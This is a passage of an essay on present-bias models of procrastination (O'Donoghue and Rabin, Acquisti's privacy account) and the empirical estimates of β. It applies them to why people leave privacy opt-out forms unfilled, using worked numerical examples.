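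Now suppose she believes her β will be 0.95. A person with that β would tolerate a wait of 11 days, so she expects to act on every twelfth day, perhaps on day 10, day 22 and day 34. But her real β is 0.9, so when day 10 comes she can tolerate the 12-day wait until day 22, and she puts the task off. On day 22 the next date is again 12 days away, so she waits again, and she never opts out.

In general, a person delays forever when the longest delay she expects to tolerate in future, plus one, is no more than the longest delay she tolerates now. Here 11 + 1 is less than 23. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that in any given situation, a person who is close enough to full self-knowledge will act, but also that for any error about oneself, however small, there is some task that the person will put off forever. With the numbers in the opt-out example, someone whose β is 0.9 acts if she believes it is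 0.902 and never acts if she believes it is 0.903.

By the long-run standard, the sophisticated person's longest wait costs her about $1.08, while never opting out costs $156.62. The objection that this standard favours a person's calm preferences over her tired ones has less force here, because even by her preferences on each day, she would rather opt out immediately than never, by about $140. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that this holds whenever someone endlessly delays a task that is worth doing even now.

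By these figures, a sophisticated person could not have left Ruth's form blank for a year. If present bias explains the delay, Ruth must be underestimating her own present bias at least slightly.

### How much depends on the way the model is built

These results depend heavily on the length of a period. If Ruth considers the form only on Saturdays, waiting means giving up a week of benefit instead of a day. A naive person with β = 0.9 would do a $10 task at once if it brought her more than about $59 a year, compared with $407 in the daily version. Nobody knows how often people reconsider an undone privacy task, so the daily version's prediction of endless delay is less certain than its exact figures suggest. In their 2015 article, O'Donoghue and Rabin raise a related problem with data. If a month's behaviour reflects 30 daily decisions, each with a small bias, a researcher who treats the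 month as one decision will find enormous impatience.

Asheim (2007), in *Procrastination, partial naivete, and behavioral welfare analysis*, finds the fixed dates unconvincing because the sophisticated person acts today only if she believes she would otherwise wait an exact number of periods. He has her act with the same probability each day, set so that acting now and waiting are equally attractive. For the opt-out, that probability is about 4% a day, which gives an average wait of about 23 days. She takes longer on average than a sophisticated person with fixed dates, but she still gets it done.

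The claim that sophisticated people always get the task done also assumes that a person holds to one forecast of her own behaviour. Sarver's notes describe a sophisticated person who doesn't, and who would tolerate a delay of one day but not two. If she believes on even days that she will act on the next odd day, and on odd days that she will act on the next even day, she always expects to act tomorrow and never does. O'Donoghue and Rabin rule this out because they want to study people who misjudge their self-control, and she makes a different mistake. But people do revise their plans in this way, so a person could know her own β and still put off a form indefinitely.

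### How an extra option can stop a person from acting

In the 2001 model, a person may have several tasks to choose from. Suppose a website offers a privacy toggle that takes $1 worth of trouble to use and is worth 15 cents a day. For someone with the same β and δ, waiting a day saves 10 cents and loses 13.5 cents, so she uses it today.

She could also do a full clean-up of the account, which takes $30 worth of trouble and is worth 40 cents a day. If done today, the clean-up is worth about $1,170 to her and the toggle about $449, so she chooses the clean-up. But waiting a day saves $3.01 of the trouble and loses only 36 cents of benefit. If she is naive, she plans every day to do the clean-up tomorrow, and she does neither task. She skips the toggle because she compares it with a clean-up that she wrongly believes she will do the next day.

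A sophisticated person would finish the clean-up within nine days. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that adding options never makes a fully sophisticated person stop acting. They also prove that anyone else can be made to stop acting by adding a suitable option, whatever options they already had.

The result depends on the assumption that a person can do only one of the tasks, and only once. That is true when she is choosing a main browser or a password manager, but not for most privacy settings, where she can switch the toggle today and clean up the account later. O'Donoghue and Rabin expect that when a quick fix is available, people are more likely to do something but less likely to ever do the full job, because the quick fix reduces the harm from further delay.

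Whether that helps with the toggle depends on how the two tasks are related. If the toggle is part of the clean-up, she would have to do it anyway, and doing it today is better than doing it tomorrow. But if the clean-up would make the toggle useless, a naive person who expects to clean up tomorrow has no reason to take $1 worth of trouble for a 15-cent benefit that lasts one day.

Caring more can also make a person do less. In an example from the 2001 article, a naive person has β = 0.6 and δ = 0.8. She can choose an easy task that takes no effort and brings a benefit of 11 in each later period, or a hard one that takes 40 units of effort and brings a benefit of 20 in each later period. She does the easy task at once. If both benefits double, she prefers the hard task but puts it off forever. If they double again, the loss from waiting a period is large enough that she does the hard task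 at once. Someone who cares moderately about privacy might therefore do less than someone who hardly cares. People who think they ought to do the job properly are the most likely to procrastinate, particularly where there is always one more account to close or setting to check. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that if extra effort always brings some further benefit, but less and less of it, anyone who is even slightly naive and sufficiently patient will never act.

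### Starting and not finishing

Many privacy requests come in two steps, such as a short form followed by a demand for proof of identity. *Procrastination on Long-Term Projects* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2002) studies tasks that bring no benefit until a person has finished both steps. A naive person may never start, or she may start but never finish and so waste the effort of starting.

The $10 opt-out could be split into two steps, with at most one done per day. The first is a form that takes 30 seconds, worth 30 cents at the average American wage, and the second is an identity check that takes the remaining $9.70. For a naive person, waiting a day to start saves 3 cents and costs 4.2 cents, so she fills in the form immediately, expecting to do the identity check the next day. But waiting a day on the identity check saves 97 cents and costs 4.5 cents, so she never does it. She would never begin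 if the identity check came first.

O'Donoghue and Rabin find that, for a given total effort, people are least likely to procrastinate when the steps are equal, because they stall on the step that takes the most effort. But people who can choose how to divide the effort tend to leave as much as they can for the second step, which makes them more likely to start and not finish. A company's count of abandoned requests might therefore be a better measure of procrastination than its count of completed ones, although some people will have abandoned a request because they did not want to send their passport to a stranger.

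### What brings the delay to an end

Nobody puts off a form forever, and O'Donoghue and Rabin say that endless delay is a product of their simple model. One thing that ends the delay is a deadline. On the last possible day, opting out is worth $139.96 and never opting out is worth nothing, so even a fully naive person opts out. But a distant deadline only gets the task done late, as when the naive film-goer wrote the report in the fourth week.

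Delay can also end because a person's bias varies. *Procrastination with variable present bias* (2016) lets β change at random from day to day. If the bias has the same chance of vanishing each day, the expected delay is a fixed number of days. With a chance of one in thirty, Ruth would need about a month on average, and almost certainly less than a year. Her delay would then mean that such days are much rarer for her, or that she does not think of the form when they come.

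The effort a task takes, c, can also vary. Someone with a free afternoon and her phone already in her hand faces a smaller c than she did the night before. Even a time-consistent person waits for an easy day, so a short delay is weak evidence of present bias.

Finally, people could learn from their past delays. Ruth has told herself "this weekend" about fifty times, and she has probably learned something from that. O'Donoghue and Rabin accept that people learn something, but they suspect that people learn slowly and are bad at applying the lesson from one task to the next. They point out that people can know their projects always overrun and still be too optimistic about the current one.

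Later work gives reasons to expect that learning will often be incomplete. Ali (2011), in *Learning Self-Control*, shows that a person who learns rationally from experience may still never fully understand her own temptations. He also identifies conditions under which she will, and finds that she does in a model of saving with present bias. In Christensen and Murooka (2019), *Procrastination and Learning about Self-Control*, a person can learn about her self-control by spending one period and perhaps some effort. A time-consistent person does this whenever it is worthwhile, but a person with time-inconsistent preferences may put off the learning as well.

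In Asheim's version of partial naivety, a person can learn little from experience. Each day she believes there is some chance that her current preferences, including her plan to act tomorrow, will last until tomorrow. When they do not, she can blame bad luck, and fifty wasted weekends would not prove her wrong.

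## Applying the model to privacy: Acquisti's 2004 account and its arithmetic

O'Donoghue and Rabin wrote about reports, films and everyday chores. In *Privacy in Electronic Commerce and the Economics of Immediate Gratification* (2004), Alessandro Acquisti applied their model to people who say they worry about privacy but give away personal details for small rewards or never install protective software. He wanted to show that someone could believe the risks were serious, want protection and still go without it. Some commentators instead took this behaviour as a sign that people had weighed the risks and found them small.

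Acquisti starts with what a perfectly rational person would have to do. Before each transaction, she would estimate the value of keeping her information private, the value of completing the transaction, the likelihood of each with every available technology, and the cost of each technology. Acquisti thinks nobody can do this, because people lack much of the information, cannot process all of what they have, and may not follow the best course even when they know it. Present bias is one reason they may not follow it, so in his examples he assumes people fully know their expected costs and examines how they act on that knowledge.

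Acquisti left open whether people ought to protect themselves. His figures for harm represent what a person expects, and he says that neither he nor that person knows the real cost. He can therefore show that people act against their own estimate of the risk, but not that the estimate is right. He also did not test the model. He made up all the numbers in his tables, and he wrote that only controlled experiments over time might separate present bias from other influences, such as attitudes to risk.

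### Changing one's mind on the day

Acquisti states his main argument in symbols, but it is easier to follow with numbers. Suppose a pollster asks Ruth in January whether she would encrypt her email in March. She puts the trouble of encrypting at 10, and the harm she expects some time after March if she doesn't encrypt at 12. Her β is 0.8 and her δ is 1. In January both the trouble and the harm are in the future, so she multiplies both by 0.8, compares 8 with 9.6, and says that she would encrypt. In March the trouble is immediate and counts as 10, while the harm still counts as 9.6, so she leaves her email unencrypted, although she has learned nothing new about the risk.

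In general, let p be the trouble of protection and h the harm that she expects n periods later. She favours protection in advance if p is less than δⁿh, and rejects it on the day if p is more than βδⁿh. She changes her mind when p lies between the two. (In Acquisti's printed version of the comparison on the day, he also multiplies p by δ. This looks like a slip, since p falls due at once, and it makes no difference when δ is 1.)

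On this account, Ruth answered the pollster honestly, because the question was about protecting herself later and she was in favour of that. Acquisti concludes that surveys alone cannot test his theory, because people's attitudes when they answer will rarely match what they later do.

"Rarely" is too strong. With a β of 0.8, Ruth changes her mind only if the harm is between 1 and 1.25 times the trouble. If she expected harm of 13 instead of 12, it would count as 10.4 in March, and she would encrypt her email. With a β of ½, the range is 1 to 2 times the trouble. Acquisti says that people will ignore even costs they perceive as very high, but in this comparison they do so only if protection is nearly as burdensome as the harm. The deletion form takes about $6 worth of Ruth's time. With a β of 0.8, she would plan to fill it in and then refuse on the day only if she put the total harm between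 $6 and $7.50.

### Deciding against a task and putting it off

Acquisti's equation for that day in March gives Ruth only two options, encrypting her email or leaving it unprotected. Her choice to leave it unprotected is therefore a decision against encrypting it, whereas someone who procrastinates still intends to do the task and thinks she will do it later.

Whether she is naive or sophisticated affects her plans when she can also do the task tomorrow. Suppose the trouble will still be 10 then and waiting a day adds no risk. Tomorrow's trouble feels like 8 today, which is less than the 10 of acting now or the 9.6 of going unprotected. If she is naive, she plans to encrypt her email tomorrow, and she will make the same plan the next day. If she is sophisticated, she knows she will refuse tomorrow too, so she drops the idea.

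Now let the expected harm be 20 instead of 12. The options feel like this to someone with a β of 0.8:

| Expected harm | Protect now | Protect tomorrow | Never protect | What she does if today is her last chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 10 | 8 | 9.6 | Goes unprotected |
| 20 | 10 | 8 | 16 | Protects herself |

A naive person leaves the task undone day after day in both rows, so the two cases look the same from the outside. But a deadline gets the task done only when the harm is 20. Self-knowledge also helps only then, because a sophisticated person who sees that waiting would mean never acting prefers 10 now to 16. Only that case is procrastination in the narrower sense of O'Donoghue and Rabin's 2001 article.

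So we should ask whether the person would do an undone privacy task if the choice were now or never. A cookie banner presents that choice, but Ruth can return to the deletion form on any day of the year.

### The loyalty card

In Acquisti's first numerical example, a shopper can join a supermarket's loyalty programme by revealing personal information. She gets an immediate reward, a discount worth 2 in the period when she joins, but pays 1 more for her shopping in every later period because the shop uses her information to charge her higher prices. The model ends after period 4.

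| She joins in | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period 1 | +2 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Period 2 | 0 | +2 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Period 3 | 0 | 0 | +2 | −1 | +1 |

A time-consistent person waits until period 3 and gains 1. Acquisti then considers a person with a β of ½. In period 1, she values joining at once at 2 − ½ × 3 = 0.5 and joining in period 3 at ½ × (2 − 1) = 0.5. He has her join at once, which leaves her worse off than if she had never joined.

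This result depends on the rule that a person who is indifferent acts now. O'Donoghue and Rabin use the same rule, but they point out that for most values nobody is ever indifferent. A naive shopper with a β of 0.51 values joining at once at 0.47 and joining in period 3 at 0.51, so she waits. She then joins in period 2, because joining then feels worth 0.98, and she breaks even overall. Naive shoppers do this whenever β is between ½ and ⅔. Above ⅔ they wait until period 3, like the time-consistent shopper.

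A sophisticated shopper joins at once for any β below ⅔. She knows that she would otherwise join in period 2, which she values at zero from period 1 because the discount of 2 would only offset two periods of higher prices. Joining now is worth 2 − 3β, which is positive. With a β of 0.6, she loses 1 overall, while the naive shopper breaks even.

The example would be more convincing if the higher prices lasted for three periods whenever the customer joined. Acquisti has them stop after period 4 for everyone, which is the only reason it pays to join late. With the change, joining would always cost her 1 overall, and a time-consistent person would never do it. Anyone with a β below ⅔, naive or sophisticated, would join at once, and no tie would be involved. She would be accepting a bad offer because the discount comes today, and delay would play no part. Real loyalty cards keep giving discounts,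 though, and the offer is bad only because Acquisti assumes that these are never worth more than the later costs.

### Protection that costs more each period

In Acquisti's second example, a person can buy technology that shields her personal information. He assumes that its price rises over time, because she becomes harder to shield as she reveals more about herself. The harm she expects if she stays unprotected also rises, as intrusions become more frequent and more dangerous.

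| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of protecting herself | 5 | 6 | 8 | – |
| Expected cost of intrusion if she did not protect herself the period before | – | 7 | 9 | 15 |

A time-consistent person protects herself in period 1. For everyone else, Acquisti sets β at ½. The naive person compares a cost of 5 now with half of a later cost of 7, or 3.5, and waits. In period 2, if no intrusion has happened yet, she compares 6 with 4.5 and waits again. In period 3 she compares 8 with 7.5, waits again, and so never protects herself.

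The sophisticated person reasons backwards. She knows she would refuse in period 3 and face the expected cost of 15. In period 2 that cost feels like 7.5, so she would rather pay 6 to protect herself. In period 1 she foresees this, compares paying 5 now with paying 6 later, which feels like 3, and waits. She protects herself one period late, for 6 instead of 5.

These comparisons leave out part of the cost of waiting. In period 1, Acquisti's sophisticated person compares 5 with half of 6, but ignores the loss of 7 that she should expect in period 2 by his own figures. His naive person counts the 7 but leaves out the 6 she plans to spend on protection. Someone who waits one period and then protects herself should count both, and half of 7 + 6 is 6.5, which is more than 5. The same calculation gives 12 for waiting two periods and 15.5 for never protecting herself. Acquisti does not make this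 calculation. It reverses his result, because the naive, the sophisticated and the time-consistent person all protect themselves in period 1 and nobody procrastinates.

An intrusion in period 2 could make later protection pointless and so spare her the 6. Waiting would then feel less bad, but still worse than the 5 unless the chance of an intrusion in that period was at least one half. Few privacy risks are that likely.

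Acquisti's conclusions do hold if the only harm is the 15 in period 4, without the 7 and 9. The naive person then compares 5 with half of 6, and later 6 with half of 8, and puts the task off both times while meaning to do it next period. In period 3 she has no later chance, compares 8 with 7.5 (half of 15), and decides not to act. The sophisticated person still acts in period 2. The example then works like O'Donoghue and Rabin's cinema example, where waiting over the four Saturdays did no damage until the end.

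Delay therefore persists only if the harm from one more period of exposure seems small compared with the trouble of the task. If the trouble is always c and the expected loss from one more period is e, a naive person waits when c is more than β(e + c), which means when e is less than c(1−β)/β. This is the same rule as for tasks without a deadline, with the daily benefit replaced by a daily risk and δ set at 1. With a β of 0.8 and a form that takes $6 worth of trouble, Ruth puts it off for another week as long as she thinks that a week on the brokers' lists costs her less than $1.50, or about $78 a year. Most people probably think so. A woman whose violent former husband is looking for her address would expect a greater loss, and the model predicts that she fills in the form today.

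In Acquisti's table, the naive person would put off protection only if the expected loss from the first wait were below 4, but he set it at 7. He chose large numbers to show that people run serious risks, but present bias produces long delays most easily when each step is nearly harmless. He seems to have seen this, since he writes elsewhere in the paper that people misjudge risks that build up gradually, and compares them to young smokers who know that smoking is dangerous in the long run but don't grasp how the small risk of each cigarette adds up. Personal information builds up in a similar way, because each new detail can be linked to the old ones.

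### Awareness of the risk and knowledge of oneself

Acquisti concludes that information and awareness are not enough to protect people. In *Privacy, Economics, and Immediate Gratification*, the slides for a talk on the same theory, he puts it more bluntly: "Not knowing the risk is not the issue." The model doesn't support the blunt version. He gave the people in his examples full knowledge of the costs they expect, so the examples show that people can fail to protect themselves without being ignorant, but not how many of those who fail are ignorant. In preliminary survey results from the same talk, 51% of respondents would not have known how to browse the web anonymously.

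The milder version, that awareness alone may not be enough, holds for people who keep putting a task off. Telling Ruth that data brokers will do her twice as much harm over her lifetime as she thought may change nothing if another week still seems to cost her less than $1.50. Acquisti's remark that the size of the danger is "almost irrelevant" is right in this case, but wrong for someone who decides against the task, because she weighs the trouble against the whole harm. When Ruth thought about her email in March, raising the expected harm from 12 to 13 changed her decision. Information might therefore help people who have decided against a task a lot, but help those who mean to do it next week only a little. Acquisti says that better information and cheaper technology "certainly can help".

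He also claims that sophisticated people fail to protect themselves, sometimes more than naive ones do. O'Donoghue and Rabin contradict the second part of this claim for a task that has an immediate cost and must be done once. They prove that, by the long-run standard, the sophisticated person always does at least as well as the naive one. The two people's results differ only when the sophisticated person acts early to avoid a costly delay. She does so even though she gives today's trouble too much weight, so acting early must look even better by the long-run standard, which gives that trouble less weight. In Acquisti's protection example, the sophisticated person pays 6, while the naive one faces an expected loss of 15.

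Acquisti is right about immediate rewards, as the example of the shopper with a β of 0.6 shows, and about a person who would rather bear the harm than do the task today. He may also be right about some repeated tasks, such as protecting oneself again on every website.

Acquisti explains the failures of sophisticated people differently. He asks how many privacy advocates use protective technology all the time, and suggests that they realise they cannot guard against every intrusion, so they begin to slip now and get used to it. But a person with no present bias would also give up on protection that she expected to fail. Solove (2021), in *The Myth of the Privacy Paradox*, makes this argument without appealing to bias. He says that managing one's privacy is an endless project, that even a rational person free of undue influence would do it badly, and that resignation is a rational response.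 An advocate who has stopped encrypting her email may be present-biased or may have reached the same conclusion as Solove, and Acquisti's examples don't show which.

### How the account spread

Acquisti and Grossklags (2003), in *Losses, Gains, and Hyperbolic Discounting*, had already linked the gap between people's attitudes and their behaviour to the way they discount the future. Acquisti added the formal argument in 2004, and other researchers took it up quickly. Ten years later Cofone (2014), in *The Value of Privacy*, called hyperbolic discounting the main explanation so far for the privacy paradox and named Acquisti's paper as its source. He also proposed a rival explanation, in which people without any bias behave the same way because they do not know how large the risks are. In his 2026 article, Cofone lists later supporters of the hyperbolic discounting explanation, including the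 legal scholar Ari Waldman and a group of psychologists who connect the bias to human evolution.

Some later writers treated the account as established fact. Abrardi, Cambini and Hoernig (2024), in *"I don't care about cookies!" data disclosure and time-inconsistent users*, write that careless disclosure partly stems from widespread time inconsistency. They cite Acquisti's 2004 paper and two later works for this, although the only numbers in the 2004 paper are invented, and it calls for experiments.

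Their model adds a useful step to Acquisti's. His shopper decides once whether to hand over her data, while their users first decide how much of their data a firm may pass on and then choose how much to use the service. Using an amount x of the service, between 0 and 1, gives a benefit of x(2 − x) now, and each unit of data that the firm passes on causes the user harm c later. If c is 1 and the firm passes on everything, the best long-run amount of use is ½, but a user with a β of ½ chooses ¾.

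In this model, a rule that requires firms to ask for consent can leave users worse off. If changing the settings is too much trouble or the bias is strong enough, people skip the settings and use the service less to limit the damage. A firm that earns money from use has a reason to restrict the data it passes on from the start, so that people don't cut back. Users who foresee their bias may also welcome a voluntary time limit on an app. Because the limit prevents later overuse, they worry less about their data and agree to disclose more of it, which can raise the firm's profits.

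Acquisti later relied on a wider set of causes. His review chapter with Brandimarte and Loewenstein, in *Privacy and Behavioral Economics*, covers three themes: people are uncertain about their own preferences and the consequences of disclosure, their concern depends on context, and companies and governments can manipulate it. *Secrets and Likes* (Acquisti, Brandimarte and Loewenstein, 2020) argues that people do care about privacy and often act on it. It reports that 72% of Americans had put themselves on the do-not-call list by 2007, and that over half of the participants in one experiment refused to swap an anonymous $10 gift card for a $12 card that researchers could trace. It attributes the remaining failures to psychological obstacles and the economic power of firms, and concludes that individuals cannot restore their privacy without public policy. Acquisti had already recommended a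 mixture of technology, awareness and regulation in 2004, when his case for it rested mainly on self-control.

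## How strong present bias is and how well people foresee it

O'Donoghue and Rabin set β at ½ in their best-known examples, and so did Acquisti. When researchers measure β, they usually find a value between 0.7 and 1. They have fewer estimates of β̂, the β a person expects to have in future, and those estimates vary more.

### Choices between sums of money

In the Convex Time Budget method, a person divides a sum between an earlier and a later date and earns interest on whatever she leaves for later. Ruth might split $20 between today and a day five weeks away, then another $20 between days five and ten weeks away. Ordinary impatience affects both splits equally. If she takes more at the earlier date when that date is today than when it is five weeks away, her β is below 1. Researchers vary the interest rate to estimate β.

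*Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation Using Convex Time Budgets* (Imai, Rutter and Camerer, 2019) collected 220 estimates of β from 28 articles that used this method. About 77% of the estimates were below 1, but the average for money was between 0.98 and 0.99. *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (Cheung, Tymula and Wang) drew on 86 studies and estimated β for money at 0.94 (95% confidence interval 0.91 to 0.97).

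Choices about money are a poor test of present bias because people don't have to spend money the day they receive it. They can save today's $20 until next month, or spend $20 from their savings today because they expect $20 next month. Present bias shows up in these choices only if people spend the money as it arrives. That may be why *Time-Inconsistency and Saving*, a field experiment in which low-income tax filers could lock their refunds away, found a β as low as 0.34.

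Imai and colleagues found more present bias in studies that made the "immediate" payment by the end of the session than in those that made it later the same day. They also cite an experiment in which a delay of a few hours reduced the bias substantially. "Now" therefore seems to last hours rather than weeks, which supports using a day or less as the model's period.

### Choices about unpleasant work

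People can't save or borrow against an hour of dull typing as they can with money, so its date matters more. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks*, asked 100 people over seven weeks how many transcription tasks they would do at various wages, immediately or on future dates. Participants chose 10–12% fewer tasks when the work was immediate than for any future date. Augenblick and Rabin used this gap and participants' responses to wages to estimate a present-bias parameter, β, of 0.83.

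Imai and colleagues found only nine studies that measured present bias using work. The average β was between 0.88 and 0.91, or between 0.90 and 0.93 after they corrected for researchers' tendency to report stronger results. One correction method gave 0.99, which would mean almost no present bias, so the evidence from these studies is inconclusive. Cheung and colleagues estimate β at 0.75 for all rewards other than money (confidence interval 0.64 to 0.86) and find that the bias is weaker for work than for things people consume.

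The clearest comparison comes from *Estimating present bias and sophistication over effort and money* (Cerrone, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026), which varied the timing of both work and pay for the same people. Participants chose transcription work over three days and were all paid on the third, so pay was in the future on the first two days and immediate on the third. The estimated β was 0.70 to 0.79 for work and 0.95 to 1.09 for money.

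Because present bias differs between work and money, it explains Ruth's unfilled form, which takes effort, better than it explains people giving away their data for a few dollars. With a β of 0.94 for money, a shopper who would refuse a discount in advance accepts it on the day only if she values the harm to her privacy at between 1 and 1.07 times the discount.

Most of these experiments may understate the bias. Researchers usually have people make many decisions and then carry out one drawn at random, so a person who chooses to work today knows that she probably won't have to. Reddinger (2025) had workers divide 30 to 50 minutes of tasks between two weeks, deciding once two days ahead and again just before the work began. Present bias was far greater when a choice was certain to take effect. Ruth's choice is certain in this way, because if she starts her form tonight, she has to do the work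 tonight.

### Whether people see it coming

To measure β̂, researchers ask people to predict their own later choices. Suppose someone plans to do 40 tasks next Tuesday but, on Tuesday, chooses to do only 35. She is naive if she predicted that she would still want 40, and sophisticated if she predicted 35. Researchers usually pay only a small bonus for accurate predictions, because a large one would give people a reason to stick to their prediction, making it a commitment device.

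In the working-paper version of their study, Augenblick and Rabin estimated that people understood between 9% and 18% of their own present bias. For someone with a β of 0.83, this means a β̂ of about 0.97 or 0.98. Fedyk found almost no awareness in a similar experiment, although the same participants expected other people to be present-biased. Ruth may therefore know that her friends will never get round to the form without foreseeing her own delay.

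Cerrone and colleagues found that people foresaw much more of their bias. Their participants chose 14% fewer tasks for the same day than for a later one, and had predicted they would choose 10% fewer. The estimated β̂ was 0.80 to 0.88, so people foresaw roughly 60% of their bias. However, the final sample was only 80 people, and the difference between β and β̂ was not statistically significant. The sessions were also a day apart, whereas Augenblick and Rabin's study ran for seven weeks, and it is easier to predict tomorrow's mood than next month's. The longer study is probably the better guide to how people put off a form for months.

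### Late tax returns

Filing a tax return to claim a refund resembles a privacy task, because the paperwork comes first and the benefit later. Martinez, Meier and Sprenger (2017), in *Procrastination in the Field*, studied 22,526 returns that low-income people filed at free tax-help centres in Boston between 2005 and 2008. The average refund was about $1,400, so people had good reason to file early, but about 9% filed in the last seven days before the deadline.

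Time-consistent people also put off filing while they wait for an easy day, so Martinez and colleagues fitted to the data a model of such people in which the difficulty of filing varied from day to day. In the last week before the deadline, 82% more people filed than the model predicted. Even that fit required a daily δ of 0.54, meaning that people value a refund about half as much if it comes a day later. With realistic patience, the model fitted only if filing a return felt as bad as losing more than $1,600.

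A "relatively small" present bias explained the pattern without such extreme figures. It also better predicted behavior that Martinez and colleagues had not used to build the model. In 2008 the government offered stimulus payments, and people who were due one filed about two days earlier. The time-consistent model with a δ of 0.54 predicted no change, while the model with present bias predicted the change well. In a separate money experiment with 1,114 of the filers, those who showed present bias tended to file later than the time-consistent model predicted.

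Martinez and colleagues assumed that people were fully naive, so their study does not measure β̂. Their estimate of β also depends on their assumptions about how the trouble of filing varies. *Identifying Present-Bias from the Timing of Choices* (Heidhues and Strack, 2019) proves that completion dates alone cannot rule out time-consistency. The stimulus response and the money experiment are therefore stronger evidence of present bias than the rush to file in the last week.

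### Preference or difficulty?

Some economists doubt that these experiments measure a preference. Benjamin Enke, Thomas Graeber and Ryan Oprea argue that people find delayed payments hard to value and make errors that look like present bias. They asked people to value payments that shrank by a fixed percentage several times over but arrived immediately. The answers showed much the same patterns as choices about delayed money, and people who made larger errors on this task also made more anomalous choices about delay.

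This objection is strong against estimates based on money, where participants have to do a kind of compound-interest sum, but weaker against estimates based on work. Ten minutes of typing is no harder to understand when it is due today than when it is due next week, and someone who finds the sum difficult should find it just as difficult when she plans ahead. Complexity therefore does not easily explain why people choose to do less work when the day comes than they had planned. It may well explain why Ruth can't say what the form is worth to her, but then she would be as unsure in February as she is on Saturday night.

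A person's mood or tiredness when she decides can distort the estimates too. In *Times Are Changing*, Zhang (2021) randomly varied the state people were in when they made choices about work and kept the delays the same. The estimated time preference differed by up to 44% between states, because people assumed that their current feelings or information would persist. Augenblick and Rabin found a smaller effect of the same kind, with participants wanting 4–12% less work when asked just after a batch of tasks than just before. If Ruth considers the form only when she is tired, she may reject it for every future date as well, and so may never plan to do it next weekend.

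### Direct tests of the 1999 model

*Sophisticated and naïve procrastination* (Cerrone and Lades, 2017) tested O'Donoghue and Rabin's claim that naive people finish an unpleasant task no earlier than sophisticated ones. Students at a British university had to put letters into envelopes on one of three consecutive Tuesdays. The job grew from 20 letters (about ten minutes) on the first Tuesday to 35 on the second and 60 (half an hour) on the third. Students received £8 on the same date whichever Tuesday they chose.

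Of the 125 students in the analysis, 49 showed present bias in choices about money. Cerrone and Lades classified 31 of these as sophisticated, because they said they were people who delay things, and the other 18 as naive. Contrary to the prediction, the sophisticated students did the job significantly later than the naive ones. They also reported more procrastination in the previous months, so Cerrone and Lades suggest that a habit of delay makes people both aware of the problem and more likely to repeat it.

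The result is a reason not to treat self-knowledge as a cure, but it does not refute the model. People who say "I put things off" may still fail to predict that they will put off this task, and they may simply be the people with the strongest tendency to delay. The rising workload also leaves little room for present bias to explain the delay. If the trouble is proportional to the minutes, even a naive student waits on the first Tuesday only if her β is below 0.57, since 10 minutes now must feel worse than 17.5 minutes next week. Adding half an hour for the trip on each date raises that limit to 0.84. Many of the students who went late were probably busy or disorganised.

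Bisin and Hyndman (2019), in *Present-bias, procrastination and deadlines in a field experiment*, paid New York University students to put lists of 150 or 200 words into alphabetical order. Some had a week to do one list for $20, and others had two weeks to do up to three lists for $15 each. Many set themselves binding deadlines when they could, but neither these deadlines nor ones the researchers set increased the number of lists students finished.

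Bisin and Hyndman used students' ratings of their own conscientiousness to identify those likely to be present-biased. These students put off a single list, as the model predicts, but with three lists they behaved much like everyone else. Bisin and Hyndman conclude that students controlled themselves better on a repeated task than they had expected to. People can be too pessimistic about their self-control as well as too optimistic. The students were also overconfident about completing the task. They often started close to the deadline, made a mistake in the list and gave up. Someone who leaves a deletion request until the last day and then fails the identity check may have been overconfident in the same way, and β does not capture this error.

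### What the estimates imply for a privacy task

The estimates for work suggest a cautious range of 0.75 to 0.93 for β in a task like Ruth's. Her form takes about $6 worth of her time. The table shows how small the benefit must be for a naive person to keep putting the form off, using the earlier condition for preferring tomorrow to today and a daily δ of 0.9997. The last row uses the estimate closest to 1 that Imai and colleagues obtained for work.

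| β | She delays if the benefit per day is below | Per year, if she reconsiders daily | Per year, if she reconsiders weekly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | $2.00 | $731 | $105 |
| 0.83 | $1.23 | $449 | $65 |
| 0.93 | 45 cents | $166 | $24 |
| 0.99 | 6 cents | $23 | $4 |

If the form is worth less than $24 a year to her, the model predicts delay for every β in the cautious range, whether she reconsiders it daily or weekly. If it is worth $100 a year, the prediction depends on how often she reconsiders it. If it is worth less than a dollar a year, filling it out would not be worth the trouble even today.

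For small benefits, then, the exact size of β matters less than how well she foresees her own bias. Suppose the form is worth 5 cents a day, or about $18 a year, and her β is 0.83. She would tolerate a delay of 25 days, and under the fixed-date version of the model she completes the form only if she believes her β is about 0.833 or lower. If she reconsiders weekly, the limit rises to about 0.856. Someone who foresees 18% of her bias expects a β of 0.97, and someone who foresees 60% expects 0.90. Both values are above either limit, so both people put the form off indefinitely.

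Over 600,000 Californians have nevertheless used the platform. The averages include people who would fill in the form on the day they heard about it. Of the 77 people for whom Cerrone and colleagues could estimate individual values, 20 preferred to do more of the work today than later, and predicted that they would.

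## Telling procrastination from other reasons for not acting

The model predicts that a slightly naive person will put off almost any small privacy task forever, so it can explain nearly every privacy form left blank. But people may also leave a form blank because they do not care, have never heard of the option or have a sound reason to wait. To tell these people apart, an observer has to work out how each would respond to a change such as a reminder, a deadline or a shorter form.

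### Other reasons for a blank form

Ruth may not mind what the brokers do, or may expect too little harm to justify the trouble. In either case, she would not plan to fill in the form, and she would let a deadline pass. Cofone cites a 2019 Pew survey in which 81% of respondents believed that the risks of data collection outweighed the benefits, so general indifference is unlikely to explain most people's inaction. Some people may still think a particular form is not worth the trouble.

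If she hasn't filled in the form only because she has never heard of it, she should fill it in soon after she learns about it. Ignorance can't explain why someone who has known about the form for a year hasn't acted, but it matters in other cases. Cofone describes two studies in which shoppers could easily see how well each seller protected their privacy. They preferred the more protective sellers, and in one study they were willing to pay more to buy from them. A strong present bias would have discouraged them from paying more now for a later benefit.

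If she has forgotten the form, she once planned to fill it out but stopped thinking about it. When a friend mentions it, she is surprised that she never did it, whereas someone who is procrastinating says she is doing it this weekend.

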